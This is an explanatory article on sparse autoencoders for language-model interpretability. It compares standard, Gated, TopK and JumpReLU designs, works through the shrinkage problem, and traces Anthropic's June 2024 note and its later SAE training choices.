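# Anthropic's Circuits Updates of June 2024 and the comparison of sparse autoencoders

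## Sparse autoencoders before the note: the shrinkage problem and two proposed remedies

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity as a weighted sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, and researchers hope to work out what each entry stands for. On 28 June 2024, the interpretability team at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, posted a short set of research notes. In the main note, Hoagy Cunningham and Tom Conerly compared the team's existing kind of SAE with two new designs, one from Google DeepMind and one from OpenAI. The new designs scored better on the usual measures, and Cunningham and Conerly examined whether they were also harder to interpret. Both designs address a flaw in how most researchers had trained SAEs until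 then.

### Why researchers decompose activations

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, each layer of the model produces a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called its activations. Each number is the output of one artificial neuron, and trying to interpret these numbers one at a time mostly fails. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

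One hypothesized cause is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in activation space, spread over many neurons. These directions overlap, but they interfere little if only a few concepts are present at once. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) starts from the same hypothesis. Cunningham later co-wrote the June note.

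If superposition is roughly right, each activation vector should be close to a sum of a few directions from a set larger than the number of neurons. Nobody knows these directions in advance, so an SAE learns them from data. Each entry in its dictionary is a feature, which has a direction and a strength that is zero on most tokens. One feature that Bricken and colleagues found fires on Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the tokens in their data and 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. That share is 98% where the feature fires strongly and 25% where it barely fires, so its weak activations are much harder to interpret than its strong ones.

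### The standard SAE

The standard SAE has two parts. Its encoder takes an activation vector x and computes the feature strengths f:

f = ReLU(Ex + b)

Here E is a matrix, b is a vector, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. A feature is active on a token when its entry in f is above zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the strengths:

x̂ = Df + c

Each column of the matrix D is one feature's direction, and c is a constant offset. Training adjusts all of these to minimise a loss with two terms:

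loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of the active features' strengths multiplied by a weight λ that the researcher chooses. Halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction would halve this penalty without changing the reconstruction. Bricken and colleagues prevented this by fixing each direction at length 1. By the spring of 2024, the team had switched to multiplying each strength in the penalty by the length of its direction, according to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) for April.

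People who train SAEs mostly judge them on two metrics. L0 is the average number of features active on a token, and lower means sparser. Mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared distance between the original activation and the reconstruction, and lower means more faithful. A low MSE is easier to reach when L0 is high, because each additional active feature gives the decoder another direction to use in matching the original activation. However, people interpreting the result would rather have ten active features on a token than a thousand.

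λ sets the balance between these demands. The April update includes runs on a four-layer transformer's residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output. In these runs, raising λ from 2 to 10 cut L0 from 82 to 9 and raised normalised MSE from 0.10 to 0.25. A single SAE is therefore weak evidence of a design's merits. A fair comparison requires training several SAEs of each design at different levels of sparsity, plotting MSE against L0, and checking which design's curve is lower.

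The penalty uses L1, although L0 is the quantity of interest, because gradient descent improves a network through small changes. L0 is a count, and a small change in a feature's strength leaves it the same, so gradient descent can't use it to improve the network. L1 sums the features' strengths, so it does respond to small changes, but this also leads to the shrinkage problem.

### Shrinkage

Take an activation that consists of one feature with true strength a, and suppose the decoder already has the right direction, with length 1. If the encoder gives the feature strength f, the loss is

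(a − f)² + λf

The slope of the loss with respect to f is −2(a − f) + λ, which is zero at f = a − λ/2. With a = 1 and λ = 0.4, the loss is lowest at f = 0.8. The correct answer, f = 1, has no reconstruction error but has a penalty of 0.4. At f = 0.8 the error is 0.04 and the penalty is 0.32, for a total of 0.36, so training settles on the wrong value. The feature counts as active at both values, so L0 is the same and the less accurate reconstruction is no sparser.

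This systematic underestimate is called shrinkage. Wright and Sharkey (2024) worked through essentially this example in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, where they called the effect feature suppression. They noted that the Lasso, a regression method from statistics with the same kind of penalty, has the same well-known bias. Because the amount subtracted is constant, weak features lose the largest share of their strength. With λ = 0.4, a feature of true strength 1 loses a fifth of its strength, one of strength 0.3 loses two thirds, and anything below 0.2 disappears.

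Outside the toy case, Wright and Sharkey trained SAEs on all six layers of Pythia-70m, a small open language model. In every layer but the last, the reconstructions had on average less than 90% of the length of the original vectors. Some of that shortfall would occur without any penalty, because an imperfect reconstruction is shorter than its target on average even if it is unbiased. They partly corrected the shortfall by keeping the encoder fixed and retraining the decoder side with the penalty switched off. This reduced MSE by about 9% and recovered about 24% of the predictive performance that the language model loses when reconstructions replace its real activations. The retraining did not change which features fired on which tokens.

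Anthropic scaled up the standard design all the same. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, published on 21 May 2024, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained three standard SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then the company's mid-sized commercial model. The dictionaries had 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 features. In each, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in images. When the researchers forced it to ten times its maximum strength, the model began to identify itself as the bridge.

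The standard SAE found recognisable and causally relevant features in a commercial model. But it left a good deal of the activations unexplained, and about 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were dead, meaning they never fired in a sample of ten million tokens. The April update had already listed shrinkage as something to improve.

### The Gated SAE

Google DeepMind's remedy came out in April 2024. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) observe that the standard encoder uses one set of numbers both to detect which features are present and to estimate how strong they are. Detection needs a sparsity penalty, because without one nothing in training keeps the number of active features small. The same penalty only biases the estimates of strength, so the Gated SAE separates detection from estimation.

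The gate scores each feature with a linear map, then applies a step function that turns positive scores into 1 and all others into 0. A magnitude path estimates each feature's strength using another linear map followed by a ReLU. The encoder multiplies the two results, so a feature contributes its full estimated strength when its gate is 1 and nothing otherwise.

Two separate encoder matrices would make the SAE 50% larger, so the two paths share weights. Each row of the magnitude matrix equals the matching row of the gate matrix multiplied by a learned positive factor, and each path keeps its own bias. A version with fully separate matrices performed slightly worse. With shared weights, the encoder is equivalent to a single linear layer followed by JumpReLU, an activation function with a learned threshold for each feature. A later SAE design is named after this function.

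Training such an encoder takes some care. The penalty should fall on the gate alone, but a step function is flat on both sides of zero, so the reconstruction error sends no gradient back through it. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore apply the L1 penalty to the positive part of the gate's scores. If nothing opposed that penalty it would push every score below zero and close every gate. An auxiliary loss provides the opposition: the positive scores, treated as if they were strengths, must themselves give a good reconstruction of x. The full loss is

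loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(sum of positive gate scores) + ‖x − x̃‖²

where x̃ is the auxiliary reconstruction. It passes through a frozen copy of the decoder, so that this side task cannot distort the dictionary.

In the one-feature example, the gate's penalty and auxiliary loss together equal the standard loss, so with λ = 0.4 and a true strength of 1, its score settles at 0.8. But the gate passes on only the fact that this score is above zero. The magnitude path has no penalty, so it can multiply the shared score by 1.25 to recover the true strength of 1.

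Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested Gated SAEs on a one-layer research model and at several kinds of site in Pythia-2.8B and Google's Gemma-7B. Because a Gated SAE needs up to 50% more computation per training step, they gave the standard SAEs 50% larger dictionaries. Gated SAEs still performed better at every site, and at many sites they needed about half as many active features for comparable fidelity. They also almost eliminated shrinkage.

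The measure of fidelity here was mostly "loss recovered", which compares a language model running on reconstructed activations with the same model when all activations at that site are set to zero. Zeroing damages the model so much that every score on this scale looks high. OpenAI's researchers later reported that GPT-4, running on the output of their largest SAE, scored 98.2% but predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computation. This is a reason not to read the Gated scores as near-perfect reconstruction, but it doesn't change the ranking, since both designs were scored the same way.

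Removing shrinkage explains only a small part of the Gated SAE's improvement. In the one-layer model, Rajamanoharan and colleagues took trained standard SAEs, froze their directions and learned only a correction to the strengths. This removed the shrinkage, but most of the gap to the Gated SAE remained. They infer that the L1 penalty also worsens the directions an SAE learns, which rescaling afterwards cannot repair. They concede that part of the gap may also arise because standard SAEs tend to have many faintly active features, which add to L0 but do little for the reconstruction. Pruning these features after training would take little compute and might close some of the gap.

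They also checked whether people could understand the features. In a double-blind study, five raters judged 150 features from Pythia-2.8B and seven raters judged 192 from Gemma-7B, marking each as interpretable, not interpretable or maybe. On a scale from 0 to 2, Gated features scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26 and p = 0.06. The researchers concluded that the two kinds were comparably interpretable, and the data support little more than that. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues), the conference version of the paper, adds that all the raters were authors or their colleagues. The raters also focused on each feature's strongest activations, so a design with clear strong activations and muddled weak ones could do well in such a study.

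### The TopK SAE

OpenAI's remedy, from earlier in June 2024, removes the penalty. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) revived a method published by Makhzani and Frey in 2013, which keeps the k largest values that the encoder produces and sets the others to zero.

Suppose an SAE has four features whose pre-activations, the encoder's values before any activation function, are 0.9, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.05. A ReLU would keep all four, for an L0 of 4. An L1 penalty strong enough to remove the two small values would also shrink the two large ones. TopK with k = 2 leaves the two large values unchanged and sets the others to 0. The researcher sets L0 directly by choosing k, so the training loss is just the squared error ‖x − x̂‖². With no L1 coefficient λ to tune, it is much easier to compare SAEs at equal sparsity.

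Gao and colleagues acknowledge that fixing k is a limitation, because every token gets exactly k features regardless of how many would be useful. With k = 2, TopK discards the 0.75 from a token with pre-activations of 0.9, 0.8, 0.75 and 0.05, but keeps the 0.04 from one with 0.9, 0.04, 0.03 and 0.01. SAEs trained this way also adapt to their particular k, and reconstruction got worse when the researchers allowed many more active features after training than during it.

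To test for shrinkage, they took trained SAEs, held fixed the set of features active on each token, and searched for the strengths that gave the best reconstruction. These strengths were higher on average than the originals for ReLU SAEs, as one would expect after shrinkage, but not for TopK SAEs. Even with the best strengths, ReLU SAEs closed only part of the gap with TopK SAEs. DeepMind had reached the same conclusion by a different method, which makes it more credible that the L1 penalty does harm beyond scaling strengths down.

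The main comparison used dictionaries of 32,768 features. At equal L0, TopK SAEs had lower MSE than ReLU SAEs and about the same MSE as Gated SAEs. The lead over ReLU grew with dictionary size. TopK did better still on a test of how well the language model predicted text from reconstructed activations. On that test, with 131,072 features on GPT-2 small, an older and much smaller OpenAI model, TopK beat the other designs, including Gated. TopK's inventors ran these experiments and trained the rival designs themselves, so the lead over ReLU, which was large and predicted by theory, deserves more confidence than the ranking of TopK against Gated.

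Gao and colleagues then trained a TopK SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4 activations, using 40 billion tokens. Only 7% of its features were dead, which they attribute to initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a loss term that trains dead features to reconstruct the error left by the live ones. Neither measure depends on TopK, so the gap between this 7% and the 65% in Anthropic's largest dictionary doesn't show that TopK itself leads to fewer dead features.

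### What a better curve leaves open

By mid-2024, two laboratories had each shown a clear improvement over the standard SAE on the trade-off between sparsity and fidelity. But Anthropic and the others wanted features that people can understand and that explain what a model does, and there was no agreed measure of that. Bricken and colleagues had looked for one in 2023 and found nothing satisfactory. Templeton and colleagues called their training objective only a proxy for interpretability and said it was unclear how to trade MSE against sparsity, or how to tell whether the trade had gone well.

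It was reasonable to expect the curve and the features to improve together, because a method that recovers feature strengths and directions more accurately should describe the model better, and TopK removes many of the faint activations that are hardest to interpret. Gao and colleagues also had some direct evidence. They used an automatic method, which takes little compute, to explain each feature by short patterns of tokens, then measured how well the patterns predicted where the feature fired. At similar L0, the explanations of TopK features caught over 1.5 times the share of true activations that the explanations of ReLU features caught, with slightly more false alarms. However, the method can express only very simple patterns, and the researchers reported that many activations of their features, especially in GPT-4, still did not fit a single clear meaning.

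Bricken and colleagues had preferred the plain SAE to stronger dictionary learning methods partly because a method that is too powerful might extract structure from the activations that the language model itself cannot use. A more flexible encoder could have the same problem. Rajamanoharan and colleagues considered this possibility and saw no sign of such overfitting, but acknowledged that they had not tested whether their features play a causal role in the model's computation.

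Raising the number of active features also gave mixed results on OpenAI's own measures. It made the features harder to explain by token patterns, but it made single features that matched known concepts, such as the sentiment of a text, easier to find, and it narrowed each feature's effect on the model's output.

Both teams said in print that improving the curve was not the goal. In the conference paper, Rajamanoharan and colleagues write that more faithful reconstructions at equal sparsity are not necessarily better suited to interpretability work. Gao and colleagues give the extreme case of an SAE with an unlimited dictionary and k = 1, which could have a separate feature for every possible activation vector. Its L0 would be 1 and its error zero, the best score possible, but its features would reveal nothing about how the model is organised. No real SAE is close to that limit, but neither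 paper could show whether the lower curves of mid-2024 came with better features, worse ones, or much the same.

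## What the June 2024 note reported

Anthropic's interpretability team had not invented either of the new designs, so it was in a good position to test them. Cunningham and Conerly, who wrote the June note, had both worked with Templeton and colleagues on the Claude 3 Sonnet SAEs, Conerly as a core contributor. Conerly was also the lead author of the April 2024 update on how the team trained SAEs. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each trained the standard SAE to compare with its own new design, whereas Cunningham and Conerly used it in their own work, so any bias they had would probably have favoured the standard design.

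### An informal post

Their note, "Comparing TopK and Gated SAEs to Standard SAEs", appeared in the June 2024 edition of *Circuits Updates*, a series of short posts that the team had begun in May 2023. OpenAI had published its TopK paper earlier that month, so the note was a quick first look at a new method.

Anthropic described the post as a mixture of emerging research, on which the team expected to publish more, and minor points that would probably never become a paper. It asked readers to treat the results like those of a colleague speaking for "a few minutes at a lab meeting, rather than a mature paper". Other researchers can use such results to decide what to check, but until somebody repeats them, the results are weak grounds for choosing one design over another.

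### Three findings

DeepMind's researchers soon did repeat part of the work. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, introduced a further design, the JumpReLU SAE, and cited the note as earlier evidence on three points:

- Features from TopK and Gated SAEs were about equally interpretable.
- TopK SAEs tended to have more high-frequency features, also called dense features, than Gated SAEs.
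- These dense features tended to be less interpretable when the SAE also had many features active on each token.

This brief, second-hand account omits the model that Cunningham and Conerly studied, the size of their SAEs, their error figures, and the numbers of features rated and dense features found. It is unlikely to have the direction of the findings wrong, though, because Conerly had read at least part of *Jumping Ahead*, whose acknowledgements thank him for pointing out errors in an earlier version of the appendix containing its pseudocode.

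All three of the note's points concern the two new designs, TopK and Gated SAEs, although its title names standard SAEs as the baseline. When Rajamanoharan and colleagues say that the new designs improve fidelity at a given L0, they cite the papers that introduced those designs. The evidence that TopK and Gated SAEs reconstruct activations better than standard ones therefore comes mainly from the experiments at OpenAI and DeepMind. The note matters more for what it adds on interpretability, where those experiments had left the most doubt.

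### What "about equally interpretable" can mean

In a typical rating study, researchers draw features at random from each dictionary and collect passages on which each feature fires. A person or a language model then judges whether the passages have something in common. The researchers report an average score for each design, or the share of its features that passed.

Such a study can easily miss a moderate difference. Suppose raters judge 50 features from each of two SAEs and find 70% interpretable in both. The 95% margin of error on the difference is then about 18 percentage points, so one SAE could be considerably better than the other. With 500 features from each, the margin falls to about 6 points. DeepMind's summary gives no sample size or margin of error for the note's result, which is best read as the absence of an obvious gap. That would be evidence against the fear that the new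 designs score better by filling the dictionary with meaningless features, but it would not rule out a modest loss or gain in quality.

Blinding also matters here, because a rater who knows which design a feature came from, and expects one design to be worse, can judge doubtful cases to fit that expectation. DeepMind blinded the raters in its earlier study of Gated SAEs, but it does not say in its account of the June note whether Cunningham and Conerly did the same, or whether they looked at more than one language model. A result from one model may not hold for another with a different size or training history.

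The choice of passages also affects the score. Rajamanoharan and colleagues observe that existing work has particularly emphasized the text where a feature fires most strongly. This is especially a problem for dense features. In a sample of ten million tokens, a feature that fires on one token in 100,000 has 100 activations, so a rater who reads the strongest 20 has seen a fifth of them. A feature that fires on 30% of tokens has three million activations. The strongest 20 are less than a thousandth of one percent of these, and they could share a clear theme that is absent from nearly all the rest.

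Cunningham and Conerly evidently thought the measurement needed improvement. In Anthropic's August 2024 update, they and their colleague Jack Lindsey wrote about ways to evaluate the interpretability of learned dictionaries.

### More dense features in TopK SAEs

Most features in a large SAE fire very rarely. In a dictionary of 100,000 features with an L0 of 100, the average feature is active on one token in a thousand, because L0 is the sum of all the features' firing frequencies. A feature active on more than 10% of tokens fires more than 100 times as often as the average.

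A dense feature is hard to interpret. Researchers usually explain a feature by naming what its tokens share, as Bricken and colleagues did with Arabic script, but few nameable topics make up a tenth of ordinary text. A dense feature could still represent something real, such as a grammatical property or a token's position in the passage. It could also be a meaningless direction that slightly reduces the reconstruction error on many tokens.

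The difference between the two designs may come from how each controls sparsity. A Gated SAE's L1 penalty grows with a feature's gate score, so a feature that scores highly on a third of all tokens is penalised heavily on each of them. A TopK SAE has no such penalty. It keeps the k largest features on each token, and a feature takes up one of those k places however strong it is. DeepMind's results fit this explanation, since JumpReLU SAEs, which are penalised for the number of active features and not for their strengths, also had more dense features than Gated SAEs. This evidence is only suggestive, because the designs also differ in other ways.

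The size of k may matter for a related reason. When k is 10, a dense feature takes a place that one of the ten most useful features on that token could have had, but when k is 200, it displaces only the 201st candidate, which probably contributes almost nothing. A TopK SAE must also fill all 200 places on simple tokens, where few specific features apply, and a general-purpose direction can easily fill one. This would help explain why the trouble with dense features appears when many features are active, although the note's finding, as DeepMind reports it, is about how interpretable the dense features are as well as how many there are.

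Whether one design has more dense features than another also depends on the cut-off, so a comparison is incomplete without it. DeepMind's summary of the note refers only to "high frequency" features and gives no cut-off. In DeepMind's own experiments, Gated SAEs had fewer features active on more than 10% of tokens than JumpReLU SAEs did, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers counted all features above 1%.

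### How both findings can be true

TopK SAEs can have more dense features, and dense features can be harder to interpret, without TopK features scoring worse on average. Dense features are a tiny part of the dictionary, so they have little effect on the average, even though they make up a large part of what is active on any one token.

Let feature i fire on a fraction pᵢ of tokens and have an interpretability score sᵢ between 0 and 1. A study that draws features at random from a dictionary of n features estimates

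plain average = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

In this average every feature counts once, whether it fires on half of all tokens or on one in a million. Someone who picks a token and reads through its active features meets each feature in proportion to how often it fires. The relevant figure for that reader is

weighted average = (p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + pₙsₙ) / (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)

where the denominator is L0.

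Two imaginary SAEs each have 100,000 features and an L0 of 100. In the first, no feature is dense and the typical score is 0.7, so both averages are 0.7. The second has 60 dense features, each of which fires on half of all tokens and scores 0.2, while the others score 0.7. Its averages are as follows.

| | No dense features | 60 dense features |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the dictionary that is dense | 0% | 0.06% |
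| Share of active features that are dense | 0% | 30% |
| Plain average score | 0.7 | 0.6997 |
| Weighted average score | 0.7 | 0.55 |

No feasible rating study could detect the difference between 0.7 and 0.6997. A random sample of 200 features from the second SAE would have an 11% chance of including at least one dense feature. Yet on an average token, 30 of the 100 active features would be dense and hard to interpret.

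The firing rates and scores in this example are invented, but the share of dense features is realistic. DeepMind's SAEs had about 131,000 features each, and even in the least sparse ones, fewer than 0.06% of features fired on more than 10% of tokens. An SAE at that limit would have 78 such features. Together they would supply at least 7.8 active features per token on average, in SAEs whose L0 was below 100. Their share of activity would be higher if many of them fired on well over 10% of tokens.

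Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, including several of the same DeepMind researchers, later criticised the usual method of averaging interpretability over uniformly sampled features. They argue that this average can mislead because it does not penalise an SAE for having features that fire often and are hard to interpret. The criticism applies equally to the June result, which also came from rating randomly drawn features.

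Which average matters depends on the task. A researcher searching a dictionary for a feature that represents a particular concept, like the Golden Gate Bridge, can ignore a few dozen dense features. But a researcher explaining why a model produced a particular word has to account for every feature active at that point, and so has good reason to prefer an SAE with fewer dense features, or a TopK SAE with a smaller k, even with some loss of fidelity.

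Removing dense features may also reduce fidelity. Rajamanoharan and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that Gated SAEs could already be close to the best fidelity an SAE can reach without dense features. If they are right, any lead in fidelity that TopK has over Gated SAEs depends on the features people find hardest to interpret, and a lower curve of MSE against L0 would partly reflect greater use of dense features.

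### Testing what a feature does

Ratings also have a limitation that reweighting would not remove. They concern the text on which a feature fires, and a feature can fire on a recognisable kind of text without having the matching effect on the model's behaviour. By June 2024, *Ravel* (2024) had already introduced a test aimed at effects, with a dataset for comparing how well interpretability methods separate the different attributes of one entity inside a language model.

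A city, for instance, has a country, a continent and a language. Suppose a method identifies a part of the model's activation as carrying the country of Paris. An experimenter can overwrite that part with the corresponding values from a run where the model processes Tokyo. If this identification is correct, the model should now place Paris in Japan. It should still answer that people in Paris speak French, because the experimenter has not changed the language. The method fails if the country stays the same or the language changes.

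For an SAE, the part to overwrite would be a set of features. A feature that raters accurately label "cities in France" could still fail the test by encoding both country and language, so the test can reveal a fault that ratings miss. But the test is narrower in that it needs entities whose attributes the experimenter already knows, and most features in a large dictionary are unrelated to such facts. *Ravel* also presents a method, Multi-task Distributed Alignment Search, which looks for directions that meet several of these causal requirements at once. This method achieved the best results on Llama2-7B, an open model from Meta.

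Neuronpedia's *SAEBench*, a later suite of eight measures for comparing SAEs, includes the test. Matryoshka SAEs, a later design that trains nested dictionaries of increasing size, scored best on it when L0 was between 20 and 200. They did slightly worse than other SAEs on the trade-off between sparsity and fidelity that made TopK and Gated SAEs attractive, so a design can do worse on that trade-off and still be better at separating a model's concepts.

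## How the comparison was repeated, and what Anthropic adopted

In July 2024, Google DeepMind added the JumpReLU SAE to the comparison. Its encoder computes the same function as a Gated SAE with shared weights, but Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained it by penalising L0 directly instead of using the Gated SAE's L1 penalty and auxiliary loss.

### Training a threshold

Each feature in a JumpReLU SAE has its own threshold θ. If z is the feature's pre-activation, its strength is

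JumpReLU(z) = z if z > θ, and 0 otherwise

The loss is

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active features)

The penalty for an active feature is λ whether the feature is weak or strong, so it does not push training to shrink the feature. But θ is hard to learn. Suppose a feature's pre-activations on four tokens are 0.05, 0.12, 0.35 and 0.8, and θ is 0.2. If θ moves to 0.201, the feature is still active on the same two tokens at the same strengths. The loss does not change, so its slope with respect to θ is zero and gradient descent cannot adjust θ.

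The average loss over all possible tokens does change, because a few tokens have pre-activations between 0.2 and 0.201. Raising θ switches the feature off on those tokens, which saves λ on each but makes the reconstruction worse. Rajamanoharan and colleagues showed that the slope of the average loss is

(average rise in squared error from switching the feature off − λ) × p(θ)

where the average covers tokens whose pre-activation is exactly θ, and p(θ) is the density of pre-activations at that point. In the simplest case, one feature with the right direction and the right strength, switching it off at strength θ adds θ² to the error. Training then raises the threshold when θ² is below λ and lowers it when θ² is above λ, so it settles at √λ.

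With λ = 0.04, the JumpReLU SAE's threshold is 0.2. The standard SAE in the earlier example, with an L1 weight of 0.4, also lost every feature weaker than 0.2. But it reduced a feature of true strength 0.3 to 0.1, whereas the JumpReLU SAE leaves that feature at 0.3.

A batch of training data is unlikely to contain a pre-activation exactly equal to θ, so the researchers estimated the slope from pre-activations within a narrow window around θ. The estimate is noisy if the window is too narrow, because few tokens fall inside it, and biased if the window is too wide. This technique is called a straight-through estimator, and it replaces a true slope of zero with an invented one. In DeepMind's version, the sparsity penalty affects only the thresholds, and the other parameters are trained only to reduce reconstruction error.

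### DeepMind's test on Gemma 2 9B

Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained JumpReLU, TopK and Gated SAEs with about 131,000 features each on Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model. They took activations from three sites in each of three layers and trained every SAE on 8 billion tokens. They mainly measured fidelity by how much worse the model predicted text when the SAE's reconstruction replaced its real activations, which avoids the inflated scale of "loss recovered".

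At equal L0, JumpReLU SAEs were consistently more faithful than Gated SAEs, and as good as or slightly better than TopK SAEs. They also took less computation to train than either. The researchers called JumpReLU a mild improvement. The comparison did not include standard SAEs, so it does not show how much the new designs improve on them.

The human ratings covered 81 SAEs with L0 near 20, 75 or 150. Five raters each judged one feature from every SAE without knowing its design, giving 405 ratings. They saw examples from the feature's whole range of activation strengths and answered yes, maybe or no to whether it had mostly one meaning. The three designs received similar ratings. But with 135 ratings per design, the margin of error on a difference between two designs would be about 11 percentage points if about 70% of features passed.

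The automated study was much larger, with 1,000 features from each of 154 SAEs. Google's Gemini Flash model read passages on which a feature fired at different strengths and wrote an explanation of the feature. It then used the explanation to predict the feature's strength on each token, and the score was the correlation between predicted and actual strengths. JumpReLU features scored slightly higher on average than Gated features, but scores varied widely within each design. Gemini Flash made its predictions on the same passages it had used to write the explanation, so an explanation that fitted only those passages could still score well.

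The ratings agree with those in the June note. Rajamanoharan and colleagues cite the note for its results, not as a source of JumpReLU's design, so the note's documented influence on JumpReLU is small.

### Anthropic's August 2024 tests

Cunningham and Conerly returned to the question in August 2024 with three colleagues, Adly Templeton, Jack Lindsey and Andrew Persic. In Anthropic's update for that month, they said the new designs usually had better curves of MSE against L0, but they were unsure whether this was a real improvement. A design might reach a lower L0 only because its training targets L0 more directly than an L1 penalty does. To find out, they had built two measures of interpretability that did not depend on L0, both with a Claude model as the judge.

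The contrastive test starts from a list of about a hundred concepts, such as photosynthesis, sarcasm and the taste of coffee. For each concept, Claude writes one sentence that involves it and a second that is as similar as possible without it. For coffee, the pair might be "He paused to enjoy the bitter coffee" and "He paused to enjoy the quiet garden". The test then uses features that fire on only one of the two sentences. The judge sees other passages on which the feature fires and guesses which sentence activated it. If those passages are all about coffee, the guess is easy. But Anthropic's researchers often found less clear-cut features, such as a "flower" feature that fired on a description of one kind of flower but not another.

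In the sort test, the judge sees the strongest examples of two features and then a new passage, and decides which feature is more likely to fire on it. Suppose one feature's examples are about baking and the other's are about tennis. The judge should assign a passage about kneading dough to the baking feature. If the baking feature also fires on tax law, some of its passages will resemble neither set of examples, and the judge will have to guess. Guessing gives a score of 50% on either test.

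The team compared six SAE variants, all trained on a medium-sized model that was not one of Anthropic's frontier systems. The usual SAE had about 260,000 features and was trained on 400 million tokens. Claude 3 Haiku, a small and fast model, did all the judging. The researchers applied the main change from each outside team's paper to their own training settings, rather than copying the full set-up. This removes many incidental differences but may have left some designs poorly tuned.

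The team chose its scores by testing them on standard SAEs. Adding features or training tokens lowers an SAE's loss, and the team kept three scores that reliably improved as the loss fell, including the sort test on random pairs of features and the contrastive test. This method assumes that a lower loss means better features, which the team believed from earlier experiments. The chosen scores are therefore less independent of the training objective than is ideal, although this method did not guarantee that the new designs would score better.

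The team plotted each score against MSE and concluded that the new designs were better than standard SAEs. This is better evidence than the June ratings because it compares old and new designs directly on something other than L0. The new designs performed about equally well, and the researchers advised against reading much into the small differences between them, which were probably too small for their tests to measure reliably. They suggested choosing by other criteria, such as ease of use, reliability at larger scale and suitability for tracing how features interact.

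### The recipe of January 2025

Five months later, Anthropic published its own training method in a post with Conerly as first author and Cunningham as second. The post says the set-up uses techniques from Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind, and it lists where Anthropic departed from them.

The encoder uses JumpReLU and a straight-through estimator for the threshold. Unlike DeepMind, Anthropic lets the estimated gradient reach all of the SAE's parameters. It also replaces the L0 penalty with

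λ(tanh 4s₁ + tanh 4s₂ + … + tanh 4sₙ)

where sᵢ is the strength of feature i multiplied by the length of its direction. The tanh function rises steeply from zero and then flattens out just below 1. A feature with s = 0.1 contributes 0.38 to the sum, one with s = 0.5 contributes 0.96, and anything above 1 contributes more than 0.999. For all but the weakest features, the sum is therefore close to a count. An L1 penalty would double if s rose from 1 to 2, but this one barely moves, so it hardly shrinks strong features. It still has a useful slope for weak ones, which an exact count lacks.

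The third ingredient is a small penalty on each feature that does not fire, proportional to how far it is below its threshold. This pushes inactive features towards firing, and the team found it extremely helpful for reducing the number of dead features. The penalty applies to almost every feature on any given token, so its weight is small, at 0.000003. In a dictionary of a million features, each one unit below its threshold, the penalty would add about 3 to the loss.

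The starting conditions also help keep features alive. The team sets the encoder's biases so that roughly 10,000 features fire on each token at first. The sparsity weight λ starts at zero and increases steadily throughout training to a final value of around 10 to 20, which gives features time to become useful before the penalty reaches full strength. This recipe worked for the researchers, but they said they had not extensively tested each choice separately, so it is unclear which parts were necessary.

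Anthropic also used JumpReLU in its next large project, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), which set out to show how features in different layers combine to produce a model's output. Anthropic trained cross-layer transcoders, relatives of the SAE that predict the outputs of the model's MLPs (the blocks of neurons in each layer) instead of reconstructing their own input. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the predictions for that layer and all later ones. The largest cross-layer transcoder, for Claude 3.5 Haiku, had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token.

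These transcoders combined JumpReLU with the tanh penalty. Ameisen and colleagues said the combination was modestly better than the alternatives on MSE and L0, though they suspected other choices would do about as well. They therefore justified the choice by the MSE and L0 curve, which Anthropic had doubted seven months earlier, rather than by a higher interpretability score. Cunningham and Conerly, who wrote the June note, are among the paper's authors, and the acknowledgements thank Rajamanoharan for help implementing JumpReLU. These links document the path from DeepMind's design to Anthropic's tools, but they do not show that the June note led to the choice.

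The penalty can also affect which mechanism a transcoder appears to reveal. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) uses a small artificial model whose true computation is known. In this model, a cross-layer transcoder can replace a multi-step computation with a sum of single-step computations that has the same output, and common sparsity penalties favor this replacement. The evidence that this happens in real language models is preliminary.

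### Does a better curve make a more useful SAE?

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) tested this question on a much wider set of tasks. The researchers trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, with dictionaries of about 4,000 to 65,000 features and L0 from 20 to 1,000. They cite Anthropic's August 2024 update for the point that automated interpretability scores often fail to distinguish between designs, which is one reason to use more measures.

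One of these measures tests for feature absorption. A feature for words beginning with S might fire on 95% of such words and miss the rest, because more specific features fire on those instead. This makes the SAE sparser, since one feature fires where two otherwise would, but it misleads anyone who relies on the S feature. Another uses a classifier that is meant to recognise people's professions but has also learned to rely on gender. The experimenter switches off a few features related to gender. If the SAE has isolated gender well, the classifier should become more accurate on professions.

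The standard SAE did worse than the other designs on five of the eight measures, including both of these. This supports the August result with different tests and models. However, with L0 above 200, the standard SAE was the best design at representing a known concept with a single feature.

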